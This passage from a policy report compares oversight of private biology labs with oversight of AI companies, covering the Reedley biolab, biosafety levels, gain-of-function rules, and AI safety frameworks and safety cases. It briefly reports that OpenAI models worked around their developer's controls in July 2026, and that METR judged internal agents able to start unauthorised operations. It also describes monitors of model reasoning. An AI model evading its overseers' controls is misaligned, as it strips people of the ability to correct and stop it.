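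Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether Europe's AI Act covers internal deployment at all. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for "own use". However, it exempts systems built solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper think a model that speeds up a company's commercial AI development would probably not qualify for these exemptions. Even so, on their reading, regulators would mostly see the company's general safety framework, not the detailed report it must give them when it puts a model on the market.

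### Information that only the lab has

A regulator normally establishes that the law covers a company before demanding information from it. Kwon and Casper observe that, with internal AI models, the facts that would show whether the law applies are inside the company. The 2025 federal bill would let officials ask for code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know whom to ask and what for. New York's law helps a little by making large developers register, but the register will not show which models they use internally. Biology regulators have the same trouble with a private lab that has never had a reason to contact them.

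Labs have some good reasons for secrecy. A biotech or AI company may lose its lead if competitors learn how it makes a new strain or trains its models. Publishing the details of an altered virus could also help an attacker. Delaney and colleagues recommend that AI companies tell regulators in confidence how they guard against dishonest staff, since those staff could use a public description as a guide. These are reasons to withhold information from the public, not from a regulator, but they mean outside scientists and journalists often cannot check what the regulator has accepted.

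Sometimes the evidence a regulator needs does not exist until a lab has done the risky work. A virologist can predict that a mutation will help a virus to spread, but has to make the virus to be sure, and the virus could then escape. The WHO heard about horsepox only after a lab had made it. AI developers similarly have to train a model before they can test it for dangerous abilities. A regulator who wants to act earlier has to rely on forecasts, and the people best able to make them are usually the ones who want to do the work.

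Outsiders have had one fairly close look at AI inside the companies. For a month from mid-February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small operation without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

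All four companies took part voluntarily, and each could have withdrawn without public notice before approving what METR disclosed about it. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. A government has the power to insist on such access, but at present it would learn mostly what the companies had agreed to show. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that frontier labs were disclosing less than before, and that independent tests did not always confirm what developers reported.

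### The lab in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in the California farming town of Reedley, noticed a foul smell and a garden hose sticking out of a supposedly vacant warehouse. The Los Angeles Times article *She uncovered a terrifying lab hidden in California* (2026) reports that inside she found workers filling pregnancy test kits, about 1,000 laboratory mice that were causing the smell, and vials and refrigerators with labels such as "HIV", "Malaria" and "Ebola".

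The business had previously operated in Fresno, half an hour away, where a customer sued it and a court ordered an inspection of its premises. According to KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty*, the inspectors found refrigerators with pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers. The operator, Jia Bei Zhu, then moved to Reedley and changed the company's name. The lab was discovered once because of a private lawsuit and once because of a smell, and no biosafety regulator was looking for it either time.

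Several public bodies each had power over part of the business. Harper could enforce the town's building rules, the county could ask a civil court for a warrant to clear a health hazard, and the FDA could investigate the company's medical tests. A House of Representatives committee later criticised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, for failing to test the vials. The CDC answered that it had no authority to investigate the company or seize samples on its own initiative. Its powers over a private lab depend mostly on the select agent list. When FDA and CDC investigators met Zhu in May 2023, he gave them a false name.

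Nobody knows how dangerous the lab was. The county's warrant application cites a CDC finding that at least 20 potentially infectious agents were present, including dengue and hepatitis viruses, but nobody tested the vials. Zhu's lawyer denies that he ran an illicit biolab, and there is no public evidence that anyone there was engineering a pathogen. The case is better evidence about oversight than about pandemics, because a lab that was making something dangerous could have stayed hidden just as long, particularly if it had disposed of its waste properly.

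Without Zhu's sales of COVID-19 tests, prosecutors would have had much less to charge him with. In May 2026 a jury convicted him of fraud over $3.8 million worth of the tests, which his company had imported from China and passed off as American. The Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted* (2026) reports that he faces up to 31 years in prison. As of March, prosecutors had not charged him with running an illegal biolab.

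Not much has changed since Harper's discovery. In January 2026, after a tip from someone who had worked there, police searched a Las Vegas house linked to Zhu and removed more than 1,000 samples of unknown liquid. His lawyer says Zhu had no involvement in any lab there. In May, the Los Angeles Times was still writing about the lack of laws on small independent labs. The court has repeatedly postponed Zhu's sentencing, most recently in October, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026). State health officials came for the last of the materials in the warehouse on 9 November, almost four years after Harper walked in, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

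### Who can judge what a lab is doing?

Once officials find a lab, they need people who can judge how dangerous its work is. Nearly a month after the search in Las Vegas, the samples were at an FBI laboratory and the authorities still had not said what the liquids were.

For AI, the US government relies on the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small Commerce Department unit that tests new models. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In November 2026, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that it had $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, reported that the British institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

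The budget of the American centre, CAISI, has not risen for three years, although AI models have become far more capable. A bill before Congress would give it $20 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million.

The centre also lacks a permanent head. In April the White House forced out a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned a few months later, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models but had not resumed publication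 by November.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an October report that three senior officials would move there because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

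The second view has some merit. Transformer describes how the administration used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. These were drastic steps for a government with a hands-off policy, yet the centre played only a small part in them. Nobody in the government or the companies is legally required to listen to it.

The British institute has no regulatory powers either, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. It has still done useful work despite this closeness to government. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports on those models list several weaknesses that the British institute found, and none from the American centre. The more serious problem is that the American centre no longer publishes its findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the White House is acting on them or suppressing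 them.

### Speed and dependence

Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it, so the whole period could have fallen between two quarterly reports. Legislation takes much longer to pass. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (December 2026) reported that several AI bills were circulating in Congress, with no clear agreement on what to include or whether federal rules should override state ones.

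Biology usually moves more slowly than AI, but the law lags behind it too. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* reports that, ten years after the horsepox synthesis, US rules for screening synthetic DNA orders still do not bind every private supplier.

A government may also be reluctant to restrain companies it needs. President Trump sees the AI industry as critical to global competition and as an engine of the stock market, according to the Associated Press, and has encouraged it to police itself. States can be lenient too. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

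Governments depend on biology companies for vaccines, for tests and sometimes just for jobs. Zhu's company found some of its workers through a public body in Fresno County that subsidises employers who hire unskilled people. An agency like this exists to create jobs, so it has little reason to check what a company keeps in its refrigerators.

The state also needs the companies' expertise. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. Several of those who do join the government come from the companies, including Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, who used to work at OpenAI. Their experience is valuable, but it can raise doubts about their loyalties. The administration's hostility to Anthropic was reportedly one reason Burns lost his job. At least one company, OpenAI, has asked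 policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

### Are state laboratories any better?

State laboratories have also caused disasters and hidden them, so private ownership may not be the real problem. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty that bans biological weapons, and its officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two years later, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson showed that on the same day, most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. Some evidence survived because two local pathologists kept tissue samples and notes after the KGB took the hospital records.

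Some of the obstacles are the same whoever owns the lab. State scientists also know more about their work than any inspector, learn of some dangers only by creating them, and may want to play down an accident. A state lab is in some ways harder to oversee, because a government can classify the evidence or send the police to collect it, and is unlikely to prosecute itself. A private lab's overseer does not own it, and an angry customer can sue the lab, as happened in Fresno.

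Private labs can avoid control by seeking money that comes with no safety conditions, closing and reopening under a new name, or moving abroad. Their investors can lose no more than they put in. A minister can order a state laboratory to stop, while a regulator needs legal grounds to stop a company and may have to defend them in court.

A private lab becomes more like a military one when a government starts to treat it as part of national defence, because officials may then also want to keep the lab's failures quiet. The Pentagon's chief technology officer already has a role in Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration is presenting model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. If that continues, an AI company could be shielded from scrutiny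 as a military lab is, while keeping the freedom to act that private labs have.

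## What controls do biology labs have, and how often do they fail?

Most checks on a dangerous experiment happen inside the institution proposing it. At an American university, a scientist who plans to alter a virus first assesses the risks, and then a committee reviews the plan and the level of containment. The laboratory needs suitable doors, cabinets and ventilation. Staff must complete training, sometimes pass a background check, and report serious accidents. Many private companies do all this too, although the law often doesn't require it.

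### The risk assessment and the committee

A scientist planning work with an organism first asks how it spreads, how ill it makes people, whether a vaccine or treatment exists, and whether the work could put it into the air. Biologists sort known pathogens into four risk groups. Group 1 organisms rarely make a healthy adult ill, while those in group 4 cause severe disease, can spread between people and usually have no treatment. An altered pathogen may not belong in the same group as the original, so the scientist has to predict how it will behave.

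The plan then goes to an institutional biosafety committee. US National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines require the committee to have at least five members, two of them with no other tie to the institution. Most of the others are normally the scientist's colleagues, who understand the work but may find it awkward to reject the plan.

Following these guidelines is a condition of NIH funding. They cover only research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so they do not require a committee to review work on a natural strain of a deadly virus. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* proposed extending the committees' work to all biohazards, including natural pathogens and toxins, while cutting paperwork for low-risk research. Institutions would also have to post their committee's membership on a public website. The new rules would still apply only to institutions that NIH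 supports.

### The four biosafety levels

The risk assessment leads to a choice of biosafety level (BSL). Each level keeps the requirements of the one below and adds more.

| Level | Typical organisms | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | A door, a sink for washing hands, and surfaces that are easy to clean; staff can work on an open bench |
| BSL-2 | *Salmonella*, hepatitis B virus | Self-closing doors, an eyewash, a way to sterilise waste, and ventilated cabinets for work that could splash or create airborne droplets |
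| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis bacteria, SARS virus | Entry through two sets of self-closing doors, sealed surfaces, and air that flows inward and does not recirculate; staff open containers of the organism only inside cabinets |
| BSL-4 | Ebola virus | A separate building or isolated zone with its own filtered air, treatment of all liquid waste, and showers on the way out; staff use airtight cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply |

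A single biosafety level can cover very different risks. BSL-3 covers tuberculosis, which doctors can usually cure, and, with extra precautions, bird flu viruses that scientists have altered to spread between mammals. BSL-3 laboratories are also common. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports 1,362 in the United States in 2008, compared with 38 BSL-4 laboratories worldwide in 2010 and 2011.

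In the United States, biosafety levels come from a manual that the NIH and CDC publish as guidance. The manual is binding mainly when a funder requires it or when a lab handles pathogens on the select agent list. Other private labs can largely choose their own level, subject to general workplace safety laws.

### Vetting, training and incident reports

Anyone who works with select agents needs clearance from the FBI, which checks for things like serious criminal convictions. In the United States, 10,639 people had this clearance in 2010. The check can only find what someone has already done. Since 2012, employers have also had to judge whether each person who works with the most dangerous agents is suitable, and to keep watching for signs of trouble. The 2001 anthrax letters were one reason for this rule, because the FBI's suspect had worked with anthrax for years as a trusted scientist.

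Training is more useful against ordinary accidents, though experienced people have them too. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents in which laboratory workers became infected. Most of those workers were highly educated and had years of experience with pathogens.

An NIH-supported institution has 30 days to report a significant accident or violation. It must report immediately if someone has clearly been exposed at BSL-2, or may have been exposed at BSL-3 or BSL-4. A draft policy would focus on infections, releases that could endanger the community, and any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, according to a comparison of the current and proposed rules by NIH (2026). It would also introduce a standard form, which should make it easier to compare institutions.

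### The US policy of July 2026

Biosafety levels reduce the chance that a pathogen will escape. Whether anyone should make a more dangerous pathogen in the first place is a separate decision, and the US government changed its rules on that in July 2026. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban applies when an experiment could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, whether or not the scientist intends it:

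1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
2. weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers experiments that might have one of these results but probably will not. The government can still fund them after a review. The policy also bans federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern" or by institutions and people abroad on a government list.

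The review starts with the scientist in charge, who must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it might, the scientist and a review group of at least five experts at the institution write a first analysis of its risks and benefits. An agency that wants to fund the work then asks them for a fuller assessment and a plan to keep the experiment out of the banned category. These documents go to a single independent review body for the whole government, which should make a recommendation within 90 days. The agency makes the final decision.

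After a project is funded, the institution's review group checks the plan at least once a year. If the work starts to look like banned research, the scientist must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. In a public health emergency or a matter critical to national security, officials can ask for a faster review, normally within 30 days.

This system depends heavily on the first step, because a proposal that the scientist declares harmless does not automatically go to the independent body. To catch wrong answers, the policy requires funding agencies to look for dangerous proposals that scientists have missed, and it allows the independent body to audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year.

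An institution that commits a violation can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The government can treat one scientist's violation as the employer's, and can punish a failure to recognise dangerous work as well as a deliberate lie. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, a false statement could also lead to a case under the False Claims Act. That law allows the government to recover three times its losses and rewards employees who bring such cases, so a junior researcher may have a financial reason to speak up.

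### Why the policy reaches only some private work

The president can attach conditions to federal grants, but needs a law from Congress to ban research that somebody else pays for. The policy's first footnote says that stopping all such research by US organisations will take legislation. For now, the policy's effect depends on who pays for the experiment and whether the institution has any federal life sciences funding.

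| Institution | Who pays for the experiment | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Receives federal life sciences funds | The federal government | Bans dangerous gain-of-function research and requires review of potential cases |
| Receives federal life sciences funds | A company or private donor | Requires the institution to identify such work and report it to its main federal funder each year, but only encourages it to stop the work |
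| Receives none | A company or private donor | Encourages similar checks, and warns that an institution without them may find it harder to get federal money later |

Suppose Tonix had paid an American university with federal grants to synthesise horsepox. The university would probably have had to report the work, but the policy would not have forbidden it. If Tonix had done the synthesis in its own laboratory without federal money, it would not have had to report it. The warning about future grants would do little to deter a company that never expects to want federal money. An interagency group is considering rules for private research, and whether such work should need a licence is for that group and Congress to decide.

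The policy is also not yet fully working. NIH's notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps all research that NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency has its own detailed requirements. Agencies had 120 days to issue guidance to institutions, but none appears to have published any by the deadline of 17 November 2026. The deadline is confusing, because another part of the policy allows agencies 180 days, or until the middle of January 2027.

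### What scientists think of the policy

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya presents the policy as the first explicit ban on research that could endanger American lives. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longtime critic of such experiments, also welcomes it. He thinks the scientist in charge should bear most of the responsibility, since nobody else is better placed to foresee the result, and that the extra steps will give people time to think. He also points out that most of the seven outcomes date back to a 2004 expert report, so biologists have had two decades to get used to them.

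The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are too broad and would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should spend more on safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Some critics want stricter rules but, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), fear that vague wording will make it harder to tell what the government will fund.

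The critics are right that the wording is hard to apply. Scientists often adapt a human virus to infect mice so they can test vaccines, and this changes which species the virus can infect. Whether the ban applies then depends on a judgment about whether the result could seriously harm society. A cautious university might drop harmless projects rather than risk losing five years of grants. But the earlier policies relied more on lists of pathogens, which leave out anything new. Good guidance with worked examples would answer much of the criticism, so the delay is more serious than it looks.

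### Four well-known escapes

**The 1977 influenza strain.** Few scientists now doubt that somebody had kept this virus in a freezer since about 1950, but they still disagree about how it got out. It may have escaped from a laboratory, or it may have spread from a test of a live vaccine that was not weakened enough. Many samples of the virus, though not all, grew poorly at higher temperatures, as weakened vaccine strains do, and several countries had taken a new interest in influenza vaccines after a 1976 outbreak at a US army base. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that a laboratory was involved, and Western scientists mostly avoided the subject, partly to protect cooperation during the Cold War.

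The answer matters for prevention because better containment could have stopped an escape, but no biosafety level would have helped in a vaccine trial, where people give the virus to volunteers on purpose. The case is also unusual. The New York Times (2026) describes a study of seven viral outbreaks, including COVID-19, in which only the 1977 strain had not come from animals by the usual route. A WHO advisory group also considers an animal origin the best-supported explanation for COVID-19, but it has not ruled out a laboratory accident because it did not get all the information it asked for.

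**Smallpox in Birmingham.** In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox. She died in September and is the last person known to have died of the disease. Earlier that year, WHO inspectors had told the university that the laboratory did not meet their standards. Its head, Henry Bedson, had planned to finish the work by the end of the year, but he killed himself while Parker was ill.

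A government inquiry thought the virus had probably travelled through a duct, but a court acquitted the university in 1979. OpenMind's *the murky history of lab leaks* dismisses the argument that cleared it, that people catch smallpox only through face-to-face contact, citing a German outbreak in which one hospital patient infected others throughout the building. The exact route remains uncertain, although everyone involved knew which laboratory held the virus.

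In August 2007 a farm in Surrey, England, reported foot-and-mouth disease, which is harmless to most people but ruinous for cattle farmers. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated in the wild. The nearby Pirbright site was the only place in Britain allowed to keep the virus. A public research institute and a private vaccine company, Merial, shared the site, and contaminated waste had leaked from a damaged drain between them. The outbreak reached eight farms and cost an estimated £200 million.

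People at the site had known for years that the drains were in poor condition, but the organisations involved had not agreed on who would pay to replace them. After the outbreak, each laboratory blamed the other. Merial used far larger quantities of the virus, but investigators could not establish which laboratory had released it. Because they shared the drains, neither had a strong reason to fix them alone, and farmers and taxpayers bore most of the cost of leaving them unrepaired.

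**Brucellosis in Lanzhou.** In July and August 2019, a state-owned vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used out-of-date disinfectant, and the bacteria that cause brucellosis escaped in its waste gas. Brucellosis is a livestock disease that gives people fever and joint pain, sometimes for months. Nobody noticed the leak until November, when staff and students at a veterinary institute downwind tested positive. By the end of November 2020, the city had tested 68,571 people and found 10,528 infections. Officials reported no deaths. The factory was making a routine animal vaccine, so a ban on gain-of-function research would not have affected it.

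### How often people catch infections in laboratories

Most accidents are much smaller than the one in Lanzhou. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 309 infections, eight of them fatal, among people who worked or studied in laboratories, based on a search of journals, databases and news reports. Procedural mistakes caused 69% of the infections. About half involved a single type of *Salmonella*, and 109 of those came from one outbreak in American teaching and clinical laboratories. The outbreak also made some workers' and students' children ill.

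The review also counted 16 escapes. Anthrax, SARS and polio accounted for three each, brucellosis and foot-and-mouth disease for two each, and smallpox, H5N1 bird flu and the bacterium that causes melioidosis for one each. The review counts a release from a safety cabinet into the room as an escape, so some of the 16 never left the building.

The real number of infections is certainly higher. Of the 309, 238 were in the United States and only 11 in China, which probably reflects differences in reporting more than in safety. Canadian laboratories must report infections to the government, so the count there can be checked. Blacksell and colleagues found three infections in Canada in more than 20 years, while El Jaouhari and colleagues describe nine incidents in six years from official records. A later review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan,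 Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), extended the period by only three years and found 712 infections. Most of that increase must come from differences in how the two reviews searched and counted.

Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that every published list of accidents is incomplete, partly because it depends on people reporting their own mistakes. A private company has even less reason to publish an accident that could alarm its customers or investors.

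An outbreak can also grow when a lab doesn't report infections. In February 2004, two students at China's national virology institute in Beijing were in hospital with SARS. In March a third student fell ill with it, and she infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected others. The first joint report by China and the WHO did not mention the February cases. If the institute had raised the alarm in February, it might have found the problem before the third student fell ill.

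### Could a laboratory accident start a pandemic?

None of the infections in these reviews led to a pandemic, so anyone estimating the chance of one has to combine the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) does this for work on a deadly influenza virus that can spread between people.

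One estimate of pandemic risk starts from the infection rate at US laboratories that worked with select agents at BSL-3. They had reported four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year), or 0.2% a year. In simulations, one infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting an outbreak that nobody could contain. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.12% chance of a pandemic for each laboratory-year. If ten laboratories did this work for ten years, the chance would be between 1% and 11%.

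They then estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The higher figure is the toll if a third of the world caught the virus and 60% of them died, about the death rate among known human cases of H5N1 bird flu. The lower figure implies a death rate near 0.1%. With a pandemic risk of 0.1% a year, the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. At the lower risk of 0.01%, it is 200 to 140,000.

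Ron Fouchier, whose team in Rotterdam had made H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, thought these figures were far too high. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he estimated that his own laboratory was likely to cause a pandemic only once in tens of billions of years. The two estimates differ by a factor of millions, although both sides had access to much the same accident records.

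Much of the gap comes from the choice of laboratories. Lipsitch and Inglesby used an average for BSL-3 laboratories, and the infections in their data came mostly from bacteria that infect laboratory workers unusually easily. Fouchier argued that his laboratory was much safer than average. His staff worked with sealed cabinets and respirators and were vaccinated against H5N1, and anyone exposed would go into isolation and take antiviral drugs. He lowered his estimate of the risk for each precaution. He also doubted that a virus that spreads between ferrets would spread as easily between people, whereas the simulations assumed a virus that already did.

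Fouchier was right that a specialised influenza laboratory should be safer than the average BSL-3 laboratory, but nobody has enough experience to show that it is millions of times safer. If a group of laboratories goes 100 laboratory-years without an infection, the true rate could still be as high as 3% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in a million a year would take about three million laboratory-years without an infection.

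Multiplying the precautions' failure rates together also assumes that they fail independently. Suppose a laboratory has three safeguards and each fails once in 100 times. If the failures are unrelated, all three will fail together once in a million times. But if once in every 1,000 times the staff are so tired or rushed that they neglect all three, the risk of all three failing together is about 1,000 times higher.

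*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* counts six SARS escapes in 2003 and 2004, including one from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan. The researcher there was hurrying to leave for a conference in Singapore, dealt with a spill without proper protection, and then got on the plane. WHO investigators found shifts of 12 to 14 hours, poor records and no procedure for reporting incidents. In Singapore and Beijing, two of the infected students were not meant to be working with SARS, so an estimate based on planned exposures would have missed them.

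The figures from Lipsitch and Inglesby are therefore a better starting point for a rule covering many laboratories, including careless ones, though they may be much too high for the best ones. Even if the true risk were a thousandth of their estimate, the expected toll would be between 2 and 1,400 deaths per year of work at one laboratory.

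## What controls do AI companies have, and what did the incidents of 2026 show?

AI companies have no common equivalent of the four biosafety levels. Each writes its own safety framework, a published set of rules that link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the company says it will apply. Anthropic borrowed the idea of numbered levels from biology when it wrote one of the first frameworks in 2023. But a biologist can look up how dangerous a known pathogen is, while an AI developer has to find out what each new model can do, and check again as training continues.

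### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with a threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model dangerous. The company tests its models for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must put particular safeguards in place before releasing it or, for the most dangerous abilities, before developing it further. Someone also has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

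OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds each in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open up a new route, and needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

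OpenAI's 2025 framework had no formal thresholds for two important dangers, "long-range autonomy" and "undermining safeguards". It listed them only as areas for research because they did not yet meet the company's criteria for a threshold. The framework therefore had a threshold for a model that could help a hacker, but none specifically for a model that works around its own developer's controls, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

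### How OpenAI handled Astra

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Although the finding was provisional, OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes. It also began monitoring every use of Astra in which the model could operate software tools.

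OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the two conditions for the Critical threshold. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on an existing test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Experts then had Astra work on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and built complete attacks from them. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model.

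OpenAI released Astra two days later. The framework allowed this because OpenAI had also decided that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. In tests designed to trick the models into forbidden hacking work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Separate software monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. At first, only a small group of testers could use the strongest cybersecurity functions, but OpenAI planned to widen access later to people who defend computer systems. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

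OpenAI lost several weeks and was limited in what it could sell after it declared its own product Critical, so the framework had some effect. But OpenAI had written the threshold, chosen the tests, designed the safeguards and judged them sufficient. The framework gives no figure for how much risk may remain. OpenAI was also rewriting it at the time, because its models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The framework required no independent approval for Astra. American virologists also make the first judgment about their own experiments, but an independent body then reviews federally funded work that might be dangerous.

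### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now relies more on a published roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

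Anthropic has now reserved the right to continue when it would lose a lot by stopping, and there is a reasonable argument for this change. In Gan's model of the AI race, a lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds everyone. However, a promise to stop is most useful when a company would lose a lot by keeping it. Anthropic's rivals also have less reason to slow down if they know that Anthropic will not.

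Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version of its framework covers misuse, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, and models that might resist human control. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews the argument for its safety before release. If the model could greatly speed up AI research, the company also conducts this review before large-scale internal use. The framework therefore partly covers internal deployment, which many laws do not.

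All three companies leave themselves some room to respond to competitors. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, though it promises to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind warns that some of its safeguards would achieve much less if other companies did not adopt them. These conditions are understandable, but in a race they could lead each company to weaken its rules because another has.

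### Safety cases

A company can use a capability threshold to decide when a model may be dangerous, but not to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. Some companies now address this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. After the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms. Under this system, the burden of proof is on the operator rather than the inspector.

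Suppose a company wants its staff to use a new model for programming. Its main claim might be that the model will not cause serious damage to other people's computers. It could support this with tests showing that the model lacks the ability, or with evidence that the model stays within its instructions even when it could exceed them. If neither is convincing, the company has to show that its monitoring and security would stop the model in time. A reviewer can look for the weakest step in this argument.

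According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review at three stages: training in a closed environment, use by its own staff, and release. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet know how the model will behave. Once the model has wider access to the internet and company systems, the argument that it is safe has to depend more on how it behaves.

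A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. AI companies could make the same mistake, particularly if the team that wants to launch a model writes the case and nobody outside the company reads it.

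### Boards and owners

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to give people without a financial interest the power to overrule management. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the company that develops and sells the models, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the board. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed company, and has no similar body above it.

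OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Their directors have a duty to weigh a public mission against profit, but only shareholders can sue to enforce it. Anthropic's shareholders can also change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees.

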